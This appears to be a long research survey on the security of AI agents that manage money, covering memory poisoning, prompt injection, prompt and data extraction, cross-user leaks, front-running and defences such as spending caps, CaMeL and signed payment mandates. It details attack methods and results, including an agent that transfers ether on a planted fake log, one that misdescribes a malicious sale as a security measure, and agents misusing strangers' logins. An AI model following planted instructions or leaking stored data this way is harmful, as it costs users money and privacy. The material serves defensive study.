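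In March 2025, researchers sent an ElizaOS agent a long Discord message formatted like part of the agent's own log. The fake log showed an administrator ordering that all transfers go to one address, the agent agreeing, and a user's transfer going there. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only that question, but the software saved the entire message.

About a minute later, an account on X asked the agent to send 0.001 ether to a different address. The agent read the fake log as part of its history and sent the ether to the attacker's address. This happened on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no value, but the steps would be the same with real ether.

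ElizaOS blocked many simple prompt injections and never showed the wallet's private key to the model. Hiding the key didn't prevent the theft, because the payment plugin signed the transfers the model generated. The user on X couldn't have prevented it by being careful either, since the planted text had arrived on another platform. When a group shares one agent, a single message can affect every member who later asks for a transfer.

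The demonstration required only a Discord account, with no optimization or access to the memory store. But it provides little evidence of how long a false memory lasts. The entry had to last only a minute, and because ElizaOS reloads recent history, newer messages in a busy group might soon have pushed it out. The agent's reply also named the attacker's address because the planted text included an instruction to do so, which a real thief would presumably leave out.

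### False memories against ordinary prompt injection

In their benchmark, Patlan and colleagues gave agents crypto tasks such as placing an order or voting in an online organization. They planted the same malicious text either as a tool result or as a summary of the agent's past actions. They also tried three sets of developer instructions. The table pools their results for the multi-step tasks across four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

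| Developer's instructions | Success in a tool result | Success as a memory | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Warning about risky content, including in memory | 25% | 71% | 87% |
| Ask the user to confirm transactions | 9% | 49% | 35% |

Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attacks succeeded about 1 percent of the time through tool results and 55 percent through memories. In one successful attack on GPT-4o, the attacker planted a false memory that every trade had to begin by selling 5 ether to a "safe account". The agent sold the ether, made the purchase its user had asked for, and described the sale as a security measure.

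The request for confirmation mostly stopped the agents from working. With it, they completed 35 percent of tasks instead of 87 percent, even when nobody was attacking. It looks like a partial defense because an agent that does less will also do less harm.

Part of the gap between the columns may come from how the researchers presented the memories. In a transcript they published, the false memory appears in a message labeled as coming from the user, and models give the user's words extra weight. If this label contributes to the gap, developers could reduce the danger by giving retrieved notes a less trusted label. The benchmark also places the false memory directly in the context, so its figures don't account for the difficulty of getting an entry saved and retrieved.

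Three detectors built for prompt injection helped little. The best, Meta's PromptGuard 2, still missed about half of the false memories, perhaps because they look like records of completed tasks rather than instructions. Fine-tuning worked much better. After Patlan and colleagues trained an open model from Alibaba on examples of the attack, the attack's success rate on simple one-step tasks fell from 85.1 to 1.7 percent, or two attacks in 121. But they didn't adapt the attacks to the trained model, and adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues had already defeated another model trained to resist injection.

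### How long a planted entry keeps working

In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared attacks that enter through an agent's planning, memory or tools. With GPT models, the agent did what the attacker wanted in an average of 43.58 percent of triggered tests for planning attacks, 77.97 percent for memory attacks and 60.28 percent for tool attacks. They report these figures both as average attack success rates and as "trigger persistence", but the figures don't measure how long a trigger lasted.

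The averages cover answering questions, writing code and driving, but leave out the fourth task, web shopping, which is the closest to handling money. On that task, the three memory attacks worked between 4 and 9 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini, never on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at least 87 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Flash. The 77.97 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a shopping agent.

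Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured survival directly. They ran agents on GPT-5.6 Luna through sequences of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. The attacker could add text to one tool result, once, usually during the first task. In banking, one goal was to make the agent send $10 to the attacker's account. For every later task, the researchers recorded whether the text came back and whether the agent acted on it:

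$$P(\text{task affected})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{followed}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

A memory system called A-MEM retrieved the planted text on 90 percent of later tasks, and the agent followed it on 23 percent of those, so the attack affected 21 percent of tasks. The researchers then had a stronger model rewrite the text based on a description of the memory system and feedback from practice runs.

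| Memory system | Text came back | Tasks affected, first version | Tasks affected, optimized | Optimized, after a long ordinary history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

The retrieval figures in the table are for the first version of the text. In the runs for the last column, the agent had stored about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack. It retrieved the planted text less often because its memory held many more entries. Those runs also mixed all four kinds of task, which by itself lowered the rates. But a low rate per task can still add up over a run. With Memora, the optimized text affected 5 percent of later tasks and at least one task in 45 percent of the runs.

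Memory design made a large difference. Graphiti nearly always saved the planted text, but its search returns short facts about people and things instead of whole conversations, and the planted instruction often wasn't among them. Letta always keeps a small block of notes in the context. In runs without an earlier history, planted text that got into the block still affected about 15 percent of tasks more than 30 tasks later. After a long history, planted text apparently seldom got in.

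Planted text can also multiply. When an agent obeys it, the software may save a record of the agent's actions that includes the instruction. In 37 to 63 percent of the tasks that retrieved the optimized text, depending on the memory system, at least one copy came from an entry written after the attack. Deleting only the original would leave those copies in place.

Fraunhofer IIS's *The Hidden Threat of Dormant Injections in Long-Term LLM Agents* describes preliminary tests on agents doing financial tasks. A dormant injection is a planted instruction that takes effect only when a condition is met. In the tests, these injections reportedly influenced decisions reliably once that happened. Fraunhofer IIS gives no success rates or waiting times, so the tests don't show how long such an instruction remains dangerous.

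### Attempts on commercial products

Companies already try to plant memories in commercial assistants, though to advertise rather than steal. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links that passed through email. Many were behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requests a summary but also instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. One financial blog used such a prompt to try to become the assistant's go-to source on crypto and finance.

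In Microsoft's demonstration with a fictional website, one click on a button added the site to an assistant's saved memories. The attacker needs only that click, and free software creates the buttons. Microsoft doesn't report how often real prompts of this kind worked, and notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. If an agent with a brokerage account saved a memory like this, it could come to favor a newsletter whose author buys shares before recommending them.

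Criminals have tried something similar on programmers. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports that the security company Socket found more than 34 malicious software packages that steal crypto wallets and passwords. The packages also plant instruction files for coding agents. According to Notebookcheck, invisible characters in these files hide instructions that look to the agent like a routine security scan, and running the scan sends the machine's secrets to the attacker. The agent treats the files as standing guidance, much like notes it wrote itself. Because the packages also steal directly, an empty wallet wouldn't show that an agent had followed the hidden instructions.

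Other reports from 2026 describe possible attacks more than actual ones. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis by the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later in unrelated tasks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four kinds of attack that research teams published within about ten days in July. In another of the four, a malicious browser extension could forge a user's click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email without using the agent's memory. An attacker who already has an extension in the user's browser therefore has little reason to poison the agent's memory and wait.

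### Recording who wrote each note

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that agents designed to save and retrieve more are easier to exploit, and that existing defenses against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning. An alternative is to record where each memory entry came from. Patlan and colleagues call for this but didn't test it, and Yang and colleagues left testing defenses to later work, so the argument for it is based on how the attacks work.

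The record of who wrote a message has to be stored outside the message's text. The ElizaOS attacker forged the speakers' names inside a single message, and could have forged a "verified" label as easily. If the software had kept each message's author and platform in a separate field and checked that field before making a payment, it could have detected that a stranger on Discord had written the whole log.

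Notes that the agent writes itself are harder to assign a trust level. If the agent reads a stranger's page and saves the sentence "the supplier has changed banks", the claim comes from the page even though the agent wrote the note. The software would have to give each note the trust level of the least trusted text in the agent's context when the agent wrote it. An agent that reads news all day would then have almost no trusted notes. It could still use the untrusted ones as background, provided that the software took account numbers and payment rules only from entries the owner had made.

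Keeping users' memories separate would have stopped the redirected transfer on X, because the fake log came from somebody else's conversation. It would not have helped in Yang and colleagues' tests, where each agent had one user and the text came in through a tool. Separation would also make a shared agent less useful to online communities, which use one partly because it remembers the group's discussions. These communities could keep the discussions shared and make only payment instructions private.

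Realistically, an attacker would reach a private brokerage agent through something it reads or a link its owner clicks. A public crypto agent with shared memory is much more exposed, since anyone can talk to it.

### Proving that a memory caused a theft

None of these studies and reports documents a theft through a planted memory. To prove such a theft, an investigator would need a log of when the agent saved each memory entry and from what text, and a log of which entries it retrieved before each payment. The investigator would look for an entry that came from an outsider, was saved in an earlier session and called for the payment the agent made.

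The investigator could then replay the decision with and without the entry, as with a suspected trigger in the weights. The replay without the entry must also leave out any copies in the agent's later notes, and the investigator has to trace those copies back to the earliest one. An entry with no matching conversation or tool result would suggest that an intruder edited the database directly, which is an ordinary break-in.

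Finding the same wallet address in the memories of agents that belong to many unrelated owners would be strong evidence of an attack campaign. Without waiting for a theft, companies that run these agents could search saved memories for account numbers and wallet addresses that the owner never entered, and check whether any agent has sent money to them.

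## What inversion and extraction reveal and what it is worth

An attacker who can't change an agent's decisions may still be able to extract four kinds of information from it. The model's weights retain some of its training text. The hidden prompt holds the developer's and owner's instructions. Stored memory holds facts about customers, such as bank details and past payments. The trading strategy determines when the agent buys and sells, and anyone who can watch the trades has some evidence of the strategy.

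### Working back from an output

The attacker in Fredrikson and colleagues' 2014 warfarin study knew a patient's dose $y$ and some ordinary facts $k$, such as age and height, and wanted a genetic marker $h$. Only a few markers are possible, so the attacker can run the model with each one and compare the recommended dose with the real one. The best guess is

$$\hat{h}=\arg\max_h\; P(h)\,P(y\mid h,k)$$

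The prior probability $P(h)$ is the share of the population with marker $h$. The likelihood $P(y\mid h,k)$ is high when the model's recommendation for that marker is close to the patient's real dose. Multiplying the two keeps the attacker from choosing a very rare marker that fits only slightly better than a common one. The same calculation could work on a lending model, where someone who knows an applicant's credit limit and occupation might estimate the applicant's income.

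A photograph has far too many possible values to try one by one, so in 2015 Fredrikson and two co-authors started from a blank image. They used the gradient to adjust its pixels repeatedly, raising a network's confidence that it showed a named person. In the best case, skilled crowd workers could use the result to pick that person out of a lineup 95 percent of the time. A simple defense was to round the confidence scores, which removed the small differences that the attacker needed to follow.

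Model inversion reveals a face because a face-recognition system has a separate output for each person. A language model has no separate output for each customer, so attackers look for other secrets in it, such as the prompt.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

The formula still applies when $h$ is a prompt and $y$ is the text a model generated in response, but nobody can try every possible prompt. Researchers instead train an inverse model on thousands of prompts and their outputs. Some use the probabilities the language model gave to each possible next word, which hold more information than the word it output. Others use only the finished text, which is easier for an attacker to get.

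In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the language model itself to recover prompts from its answers. The model already converts prompts into internal vectors and vectors into text, so they trained only a small encoder to turn answers into vectors from which the model can reconstruct the prompt. The encoder first learns to give similar vectors to different answers to the same prompt, then trains on known pairs of answers and prompts.

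Their main test used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and measured success with BLEU, which scores the overlap between two texts' word sequences from 0 to 100. Across nine datasets, their method beat methods that use a separate inverse model by an average of 4.77 points. One of those methods, Output2prompt, scored 35 on users' prompts and 21 on developers' hidden instructions. Its versions of the hidden instructions scored 91 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, but none matched the original word for word.

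A competitor copying a customer-service bot might need only the meaning of the reconstructed text. For a trading agent, a reconstruction could correctly show that the owner uses a stop-loss (a rule to sell once the price falls by a set amount) but get the amount wrong.

The attacker also needs the model's weights and some of the agent's answers. An attacker can get both when a public website runs an open model from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Robinhood's in-app agents use closed models and answer only their owners.

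The company that hosts a model is in a much better position. Most owners send it readable prompts, so it doesn't need to invert anything. Some privacy tools scramble a prompt on the owner's computer and send the host only altered vectors. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) recovered 73.5 percent of the word fragments in prompts protected by one such tool, against 26.2 percent for the best earlier attack. In a medical example with a larger model, it recovered the patient's age, sex and antidepressant, but gave her pulse as 110 instead of 132. If numbers are generally harder to recover, balances and price limits would be safer than names, but one example isn't enough to establish that.

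### Training text and the people in it

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups model inversion with training-data extraction and membership inference because all three use a model to learn about its training data. Extraction recovers a passage of the training text. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tests whether it was in the training data.

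Models are most likely to memorize text that appears many times in their training data. An attacker can supply the opening of a passage and see whether the model continues it word for word, or have the model generate a lot of text and pick out what looks memorized. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually produced other text, including people's contact details, and the researchers recovered more than 10,000 memorized passages for about $200. OpenAI later blocked such requests.

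*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that memorized text can still be extracted from a model when software adds retrieved documents to the prompt, and that some passages can be extracted only then.

Passages from the public web are of little use to a thief, but a financial firm that fine-tunes a model on customers' emails or past trades has more to lose from extraction. The firm can keep account numbers out of the training data and let the agent look them up in a database, but an attacker may then try to get them through the agent's tools. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of attack. This attack is harder in one respect, because the attacker's request must first make the agent choose the right tool and write a suitable query.

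The simplest membership test measures how well a model predicts a record, since models predict text from their training data slightly better than other text. A stronger test compares the score with those of similar models trained with and without the record:

$$\Lambda=\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{record in the training data})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{record not in the training data})}$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests the record was in the training data. With large language models, the ratio is usually close to 1, because a model sees most of its training text only once or a few times. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues found the tests they tried did barely better than guessing on most kinds of text. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues did somewhat better by training many comparison models, which few attackers could afford.

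Even a much better test would flag mostly non-members if members were rare. Suppose one in 1,000 people on a list is in a bank's training data, and a test correctly flags half of the people in the data and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Only about 1 percent of the people it flags would be in the data.

Such a test is easier to apply to an agent's memory, because the context holds a limited number of notes about one person instead of trillions of words. *MRMMIA* presents a membership test for the stored memories of chat agents. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who reads only a model's routine writing and infers whether a certain fact about the user was in its context. In one example, the attacker did better than chance even though the text never mentioned the fact. An agent that haggles over a price might write in a way that reveals its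 owner is in a hurry.

### Getting data out of an agent's memory

Stored memory is the most practical target of the four. It holds current facts about real customers, and developers build agents to bring those facts up when they seem relevant.

*SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that only requires sending messages to the model. The researchers put private data, such as bank account and social security numbers, in the model's context and asked for the data with some characters changed. A model trained to protect private data is less likely to refuse this request, because the altered string looks less sensitive. The attacker knows how the characters were changed and can work backward to a short list of possible originals.

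The researchers allowed up to 20 guesses. On the first attempt, the attack recovered the real value in 70.4 percent of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.5 percent with GPT-5.4. An older attack called MEXTRA, which tells the model to retrieve its memory before doing anything else, never worked on Claude and worked 19.6 percent of the time on GPT-5.4. A model's refusal of a direct request is therefore weak evidence that it will protect the same data from a disguised request.

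Successful attacks took 5.45 guesses on average. That is no obstacle if the attacker can check each guess privately, but a phone that locks after a few wrong codes would stop many of these attacks. The attacker must also have a way to talk to an agent that has somebody else's data in its context. Most private brokerage agents don't allow this, but a bank's customer-service agent might.

*SwarmLeak* (2026) tested that kind of exposure with models explicitly instructed to keep retrieved records confidential. Attackers obtained at least one protected field in 99.4 percent of conversations with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and in none with Muse Glimmer 30B. Groups of coordinated attackers did no better than single attackers with the same budget. A single attacker typically got most of a record in one reply, so ending the conversation after the first leak would be too late. Even if only 0.6 percent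 of conversations leaked a field, an attacker who kept starting new ones would have an even chance of a leak after about 115 independent attempts.

Companies can keep each customer's memory separate to block attacks by other users. In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) got around this separation with a tool-based attack that they also named SPORE. The attacker offers a useful tool, such as a weather service, and somebody connects it to the agent. The agent's software uses each reply from the tool to search memory, so a reply that mentions diabetes brings up notes about diabetes. If the agent includes those notes in its next call to the tool, the attacker receives them.

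The tool's replies have to instruct the agent to send the notes and also steer the search. Doing both in one reply works badly, because the search then reflects the wording of the command as well as the topic, and the same notes keep coming back. Gao and colleagues' tool sends the command once. The command stays in the conversation, so later replies need only name a topic, and the tool selects topics far from those already covered. Before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, the tool can also plant text that restarts the process later.

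The table gives the share of 200 stored medical conversations that the attacker recovered. Dify and Coze are commercial platforms for building agents. The researchers ran their own agents on these platforms with test data.

| How often the user called on the attacker's tool | Laboratory agent with GPT-5-mini | Dify | Coze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequently | 80.0% | 53.0% | 60.5% |
| Occasionally (20 times in the laboratory), with other requests in the same session | 47.0% | 46.5% | 67.5% |
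| Once, with later requests in new sessions | 76.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |

In the laboratory, the attacker recovered more from one use of the tool than from 20. In that test, the planted text was in long-term memory, and the user then made 200 requests related to its topic, so the agent kept retrieving it. When later requests were mostly unrelated to the topic, the attacker recovered 42.0 percent.

An owner might notice that something was wrong, because in the test with frequent use the GPT-5-mini agent properly answered only 61.5 percent of requests. Instructing the agent not to send out private data lowered the recovery rate from 80.0 to 32.5 percent, and having another model filter the tool's replies lowered it to 54.0 percent. Gao and colleagues prefer to have the platform decide which records each tool may receive, since a weather service, for example, never needs an account number.

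An attacker may be able to leak an agent's private memories without a tool, by posting where the agent reads. *Is it my preference?* (2026) reports an average success rate of 69.57 percent for this attack, which works by first getting the post into the agent's memory.

### Leaks between users and after deletion

A shared memory can expose one customer's data to another even without an attacker. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) stored 763 past logins from all users of a set of simulated apps in one memory. Searching that memory returned another user's login for 84.7 percent of the apps an agent needed, though the agents rarely used those logins.

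But when the researchers removed the user's own login and presented a stranger's as the user's record, seven agents used the stranger's login in 80 to 94 percent of runs and changed the stranger's account in up to 43 percent. Labeling each login with its owner's name reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to one. The 84.7 percent figure alone greatly overstates the harm, but a leaked login, unlike most other information an attacker might extract, can let an agent act on somebody else's account.

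Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) argue that existing privacy tests miss leaks inside an organization's shared agents, because they mostly cover agents that have one user or belong to different owners.

Deleting a fact doesn't always remove it. In *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) had agents delete facts about invented users, then tried to reconstruct the facts from what remained. They recovered 18.3 percent from related text and 12.0 percent from photos stored with other facts. In one case, images of a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline were enough to recover a deleted preference for diving in warm water. Removing photos with related content lowered the recovery rate from photos to 2.0 percent, but it also removed 21 percent of the photos the user wanted to keep. If a customer asks a bank's agent to forget something, the agent's confirmation of deletion may therefore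 be wrong. An outsider would still need access to the user's agent or data to exploit this.

### Inferring a strategy from its trades

A trade is an output of the agent, so an observer can work back from it to the owner's instructions. In a hypothetical case, an observer knows that an agent sells a stock once it falls 5, 10 or 15 percent below the purchase price, and considers the three thresholds equally likely. If the stock falls 5 percent and the agent sells, the observer can infer that the threshold is 5 percent.

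The observer has tested a copy of the agent with each setting. At a fall of 5 percent, the copy sells 90 percent of the time with the 5 percent threshold, 10 percent of the time with the 10 percent threshold, and 5 percent of the time with the 15 percent threshold, because it occasionally sells for other reasons. The probability that the real threshold is 5 percent is then

$$\frac{\tfrac13\times 0.9}{\tfrac13\times 0.9+\tfrac13\times 0.1+\tfrac13\times 0.05}\approx 85.7\%$$

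The other two thresholds have probabilities of 9.5 and 4.8 percent. A second, independent sale in the same circumstances would raise the probability of the 5 percent threshold to 98.5 percent. The result also depends on the observer's starting assumption. If the observer had first given the 5 percent threshold only a one-in-ten chance and split the rest evenly between the other two, a single sale would have raised that chance to 57 percent.

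This method requires the observer to know which trades belong to the agent. On a public blockchain, anyone can follow a wallet's trades. A brokerage customer's orders are mixed with other people's, so a stranger usually can't tell which ones came from a particular agent.

### What copying and front-running cost

Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues (2026), in *The CoinAlg Bind*, studied algorithms that many investors share. If the public can predict such an algorithm's trades, outsiders can trade ahead of it. If the algorithm is secret, its developer or another insider can do the same without the investors knowing.

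They measure secrecy by the gap between the trades that the public would predict and those the algorithm really tends to make:

$$\delta=\frac12\sum_{\tau}\left|\pi_{\text{public}}(\tau)-\pi(\tau)\right|$$

Here $\tau$ is a possible trade, $\pi_{\text{public}}(\tau)$ is the probability outsiders assign to it, and $\pi(\tau)$ is its real probability. If outsiders consider a purchase and a sale equally likely but the algorithm buys 90 percent of the time, the gap is 0.4. If the gap is zero, outsiders can predict the algorithm as well as an insider can.

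Someone who knows the next trade can copy it a moment earlier, at a better price. In a sandwich attack, the attacker buys just before a large purchase and sells just after it has pushed the price up. If the two met only once, the victim could stop the attack by refusing to pay more than the current price. But when they meet repeatedly, the attacker can threaten to push the price past the victim's limit every time, which blocks all of the victim's trades. If the attacker can commit to this threat, the victim does better by setting a looser limit and giving up part of the profit.

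To estimate the cost, Fábrega and colleagues simulated an algorithm that always predicted future prices correctly. They used data from June 2024 to July 2025 from Uniswap, a crypto exchange that runs on a blockchain. The algorithm lost some profit to the attacker in all 3,072 combinations of conditions they tried. They illustrated the size of the loss with an algorithm that started with 300 ether, roughly $1 million at mid-2024 prices.

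| What the attacker knew and did | Effect on the algorithm's profit |
|---|---|
| Knew the trades and copied them one block earlier | The attacker took nearly all of it |
| Knew the trades and sandwiched them | Fell by 27.6% |
| Knew only whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale, about two minutes ahead | Fell by 17.8% |

A single leaked bit per trade therefore did almost two-thirds as much damage as full knowledge did in the other sandwich attack. An attacker who infers a strategy only roughly could still profit if the algorithm trades enough to move the price.

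Perfect predictions overstate the value of copying a strategy, because someone who copies a real one also copies its mistakes. Sandwich attacks don't depend on good predictions, but the attacker has to pay fees. In the pool used for the examples, these came to at least 0.1 percent of what the attacker put in, so the simulated attacker ignored trades that barely moved the price. It would ignore a typical Robinhood agent's order for a large company's stock for the same reason.

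The five robo-advisers and seven AI-run crypto funds that Fábrega and colleagues list all keep their algorithms secret, so their investors have more to fear from insiders than from strangers. The researchers suggest that the software randomize the exact time of a trade, which would make it harder to sandwich even for an insider. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, also call the conflict between privacy and fairness unavoidable, but the two papers share several authors, so this is not independent support.

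### Whether the information is worth stealing

A thief who has a customer's payment history must still deceive the customer or the bank to get any money. Criminals can also buy personal data from ordinary breaches, so one agent's notes may not justify a complicated attack.

An agent's notes are recent and detailed. A caller who knows which supplier a company paid yesterday, how much it paid and what it bought can give a convincing reason to change the supplier's bank details. A leaked prompt can also make another attack more likely to succeed. If it shows that the agent asks for approval only above $500, a thief can write a prompt injection that requests $490.

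The value of that help depends on how many agents share the secret. Suppose a developer's hidden instructions raise the chance of stealing a $1,700 balance from 1 to 5 percent. For one account, they are worth

$$(0.05-0.01)\times 1{,}700=68\text{ dollars}$$

to the thief. If 1,000 customers' agents use the same instructions, they are worth $68,000, before the cost of carrying out the attacks. One customer's own instructions don't have this multiplier.

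The four targets are also exposed to different people. Anyone who can chat with a public agent can try to extract its prompt or shared memory, and if the agent trades on a blockchain, they can also watch its trades. The owner of a private brokerage agent could expose it by connecting another tool to it, which is possible for customers who bring their own agents to Robinhood or Interactive Brokers. Training data matters mainly when a firm has fine-tuned the model on customer records.

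People have extracted prompts from real products. In February 2023, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to print its hidden instructions, including its code name, Sydney, by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. Liu acted out of curiosity and stole nothing, but he showed that an outsider could extract a prompt without the model's weights or an inverse model.

Criminals have also used agents to find secrets. In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular set of programming tools. The malware prompted AI coding agents on victims' computers to search for crypto wallets and login keys, and it uploaded stolen data to public pages on GitHub. The malware was already on the computer and used the agents to search it, which is different from extracting an agent's own memory.

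Trading ahead of other people's orders is common on public blockchains. The attackers usually see the pending orders, so they don't have to infer a strategy. Fábrega and colleagues simulated their case because, they write, truly transparent shared algorithms don't exist yet. Researchers also carried out all the attacks on agent memory described here. No publicized theft from an agent began with model inversion or a membership test.

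Such a theft would be hard to recognize, since a leak leaves the original data in place and the fraud may come months later through a phone call. Companies could look for leaks by adding a fake supplier to some agents' memories, with a different bank account number for each agent. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use these numbers, so a payment request or call that mentions one would show that data had leaked and which agent it came from.

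## Whether limits outside the model make the attacks harmless

Apart from leaks, every attack described so far does its damage through a payment or an order that ordinary software has to carry out. That software can block the payment or order, whatever has happened to the model. How much this protects an owner depends on what the software checks and whether the harmful action looks different from a normal one.

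### Checks between the model and the money

Suppose an agent asks to send $180 to a certain account. The software looks up the account number on a list of allowed payees that only the owner can edit. It adds the $180 to what the agent has already spent that day and compares the total with a cap. Above a threshold, it also waits for the owner to approve. A payment of amount $a$ to payee $p$ goes through only if

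$$p\in \mathcal{L},\qquad S+a\le C,\qquad a\le H\ \text{ or the owner approves}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the list, $S$ is the amount spent so far that day, $C$ is the daily cap and $H$ is the approval threshold.

Small mistakes can defeat these checks. If the software adds a payment to the total only after the bank confirms it, ten requests of $180 in the same second could all pass a $200 cap. The approval screen has to take the payee and amount from the payment request, not from the model's description, because a fooled model can make a bad payment sound safe. A crypto owner can put the cap in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain, but Mao and colleagues point out that changing the cap then costs a fee and takes time.

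A trading agent needs other limits. A position limit restricts how many shares it may hold. A loss limit stops it from trading once it has lost a set amount. The software calculates the loss from the broker's prices, not from anything the model has read. A halt freezes new orders when the price moves abnormally fast, without waiting for the model, which can be slow. When Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design, it needed more than four minutes per decision.

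People can also switch limits off. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,627 positions held over six and a half months by four crypto-trading agents from the authors' own company, Hygentra. Most of the trades were simulated at live prices. Software outside the model carried out the stop-losses, and 97.5 percent of the total loss stayed within the declared stops. But between August 13 and 25, when nobody was attacking the agents, a configuration flag disabled that software, which left them without it for about 6 percent of the period.

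### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

These limits leave the model free to choose its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al.) describes CaMeL, a system that keeps a stranger's text from influencing that choice. When an owner types "pay this month's invoice from Hollis Paper", a planner model receives only this sentence and writes a short program that finds the email, gets the amount and account number from it, and makes one payment. A second model reads the email and returns the two values. It has no tools, so an instruction in the email to empty the account can't add a payment to the program.

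The email can still change the values, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains. A thief who sends a fake invoice with their own account number could get paid. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from, and a policy checks this before a tool runs. The policy might allow payments only to account numbers from the owner's address book.

That policy would also block the owner's real request if Hollis Paper's account number appears only on its invoice, so the added security means the agent completes fewer legitimate tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent for an agent with no defense. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reported that CaMeL, with its policies switched on, completed only 18 of 48 tasks (37.5 percent) with each of two models. The results probably differ because the tests used different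 tasks and policies of different strictness.

The loss may not be inherent in the approach. The same paper's design completed roughly twice as many tasks with its checks always on. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes another design that completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without splitting the work between two models. It stopped every attack except one, which hardly counts as a success because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel.

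Some requests don't suit a fixed plan. If the owner says "do what my accountant's email asks", the email has to determine the actions. Policies are also hard to write for an agent that operates a screen, because the same kind of click can open a menu or place an order.

False information gets through for a different reason. A trading agent might plan to sell if the news about a company is bad and otherwise hold. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, uses the term "branch steering" for cases where untrusted data determines which planned branch an agent follows without adding a new one. A false report of an arrest would make the trading agent sell, even though it followed its plan correctly.

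### What a signed authorization proves

Payment companies want to attach a signed statement of what the customer authorized to the payment itself. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in 2025. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, set out how its version 0.2 handles a purchase when the customer is away:

1. The agent drafts an "open mandate" with the customer's conditions, such as running shoes for at most $120 from either of two stores.
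2. A screen that no language model controls shows the draft to the customer, who approves it. The signed mandate names the agent's public key, so another agent can't use it.
3. The agent later fills a cart, and the store signs the checkout details.
4. The agent signs one mandate for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the store's signed checkout, so nobody can move the payment to a different cart.
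5. The store and the company that supplies the payment credential check the signatures and conditions before any money moves.

This stops forged orders and prevents the agent from paying $121 for a pair of shoes. But if an altered photo makes the agent choose a worse pair for $119, every signature is still valid. The agent also drafts the conditions, so if an attacker tricks it into writing $1,200, the customer has to notice the wrong amount on the screen. And when the mandate names a marketplace, the customer may not know which of its sellers supplies the goods.

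Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high, including manipulation of what the agent reads before it signs. They built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2 in the summer of 2026.

The standards are still in development. In April, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, and released the version that allows purchases with nobody present. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is writing payment specifications based on AP2. Mastercard has also made a related contribution called Verifiable Intent, according to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer. EMVCo, the body responsible for chip card specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents that pay by card. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*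 (2026), merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely tell each other what a customer authorized an agent to do, and the framework would give them a way to find out.

x402, a protocol that Coinbase released in May 2025, is for small payments between programs. An agent requests some data, the server replies with a price, and the agent sends the request again with a signed payment. A third party called a facilitator verifies the payment and submits it to a blockchain. None of these steps checks whether the owner wanted the data.

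*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes ways to cheat both buyers and sellers. On one live service, a single payment bought the same resource 248 times, because the server did not record the payment as used before delivering. In another attack, an observer submitted the customer's payment first, so the customer paid and got nothing. In the test most relevant to agents' owners, the researchers rewrote one server's description in a directory and attracted 71.8 percent of agents' choices to it before any payment took place. The payments that follow such a choice are valid. The tests date from May, and the developers may have fixed some of the flaws since the researchers reported them to Coinbase.

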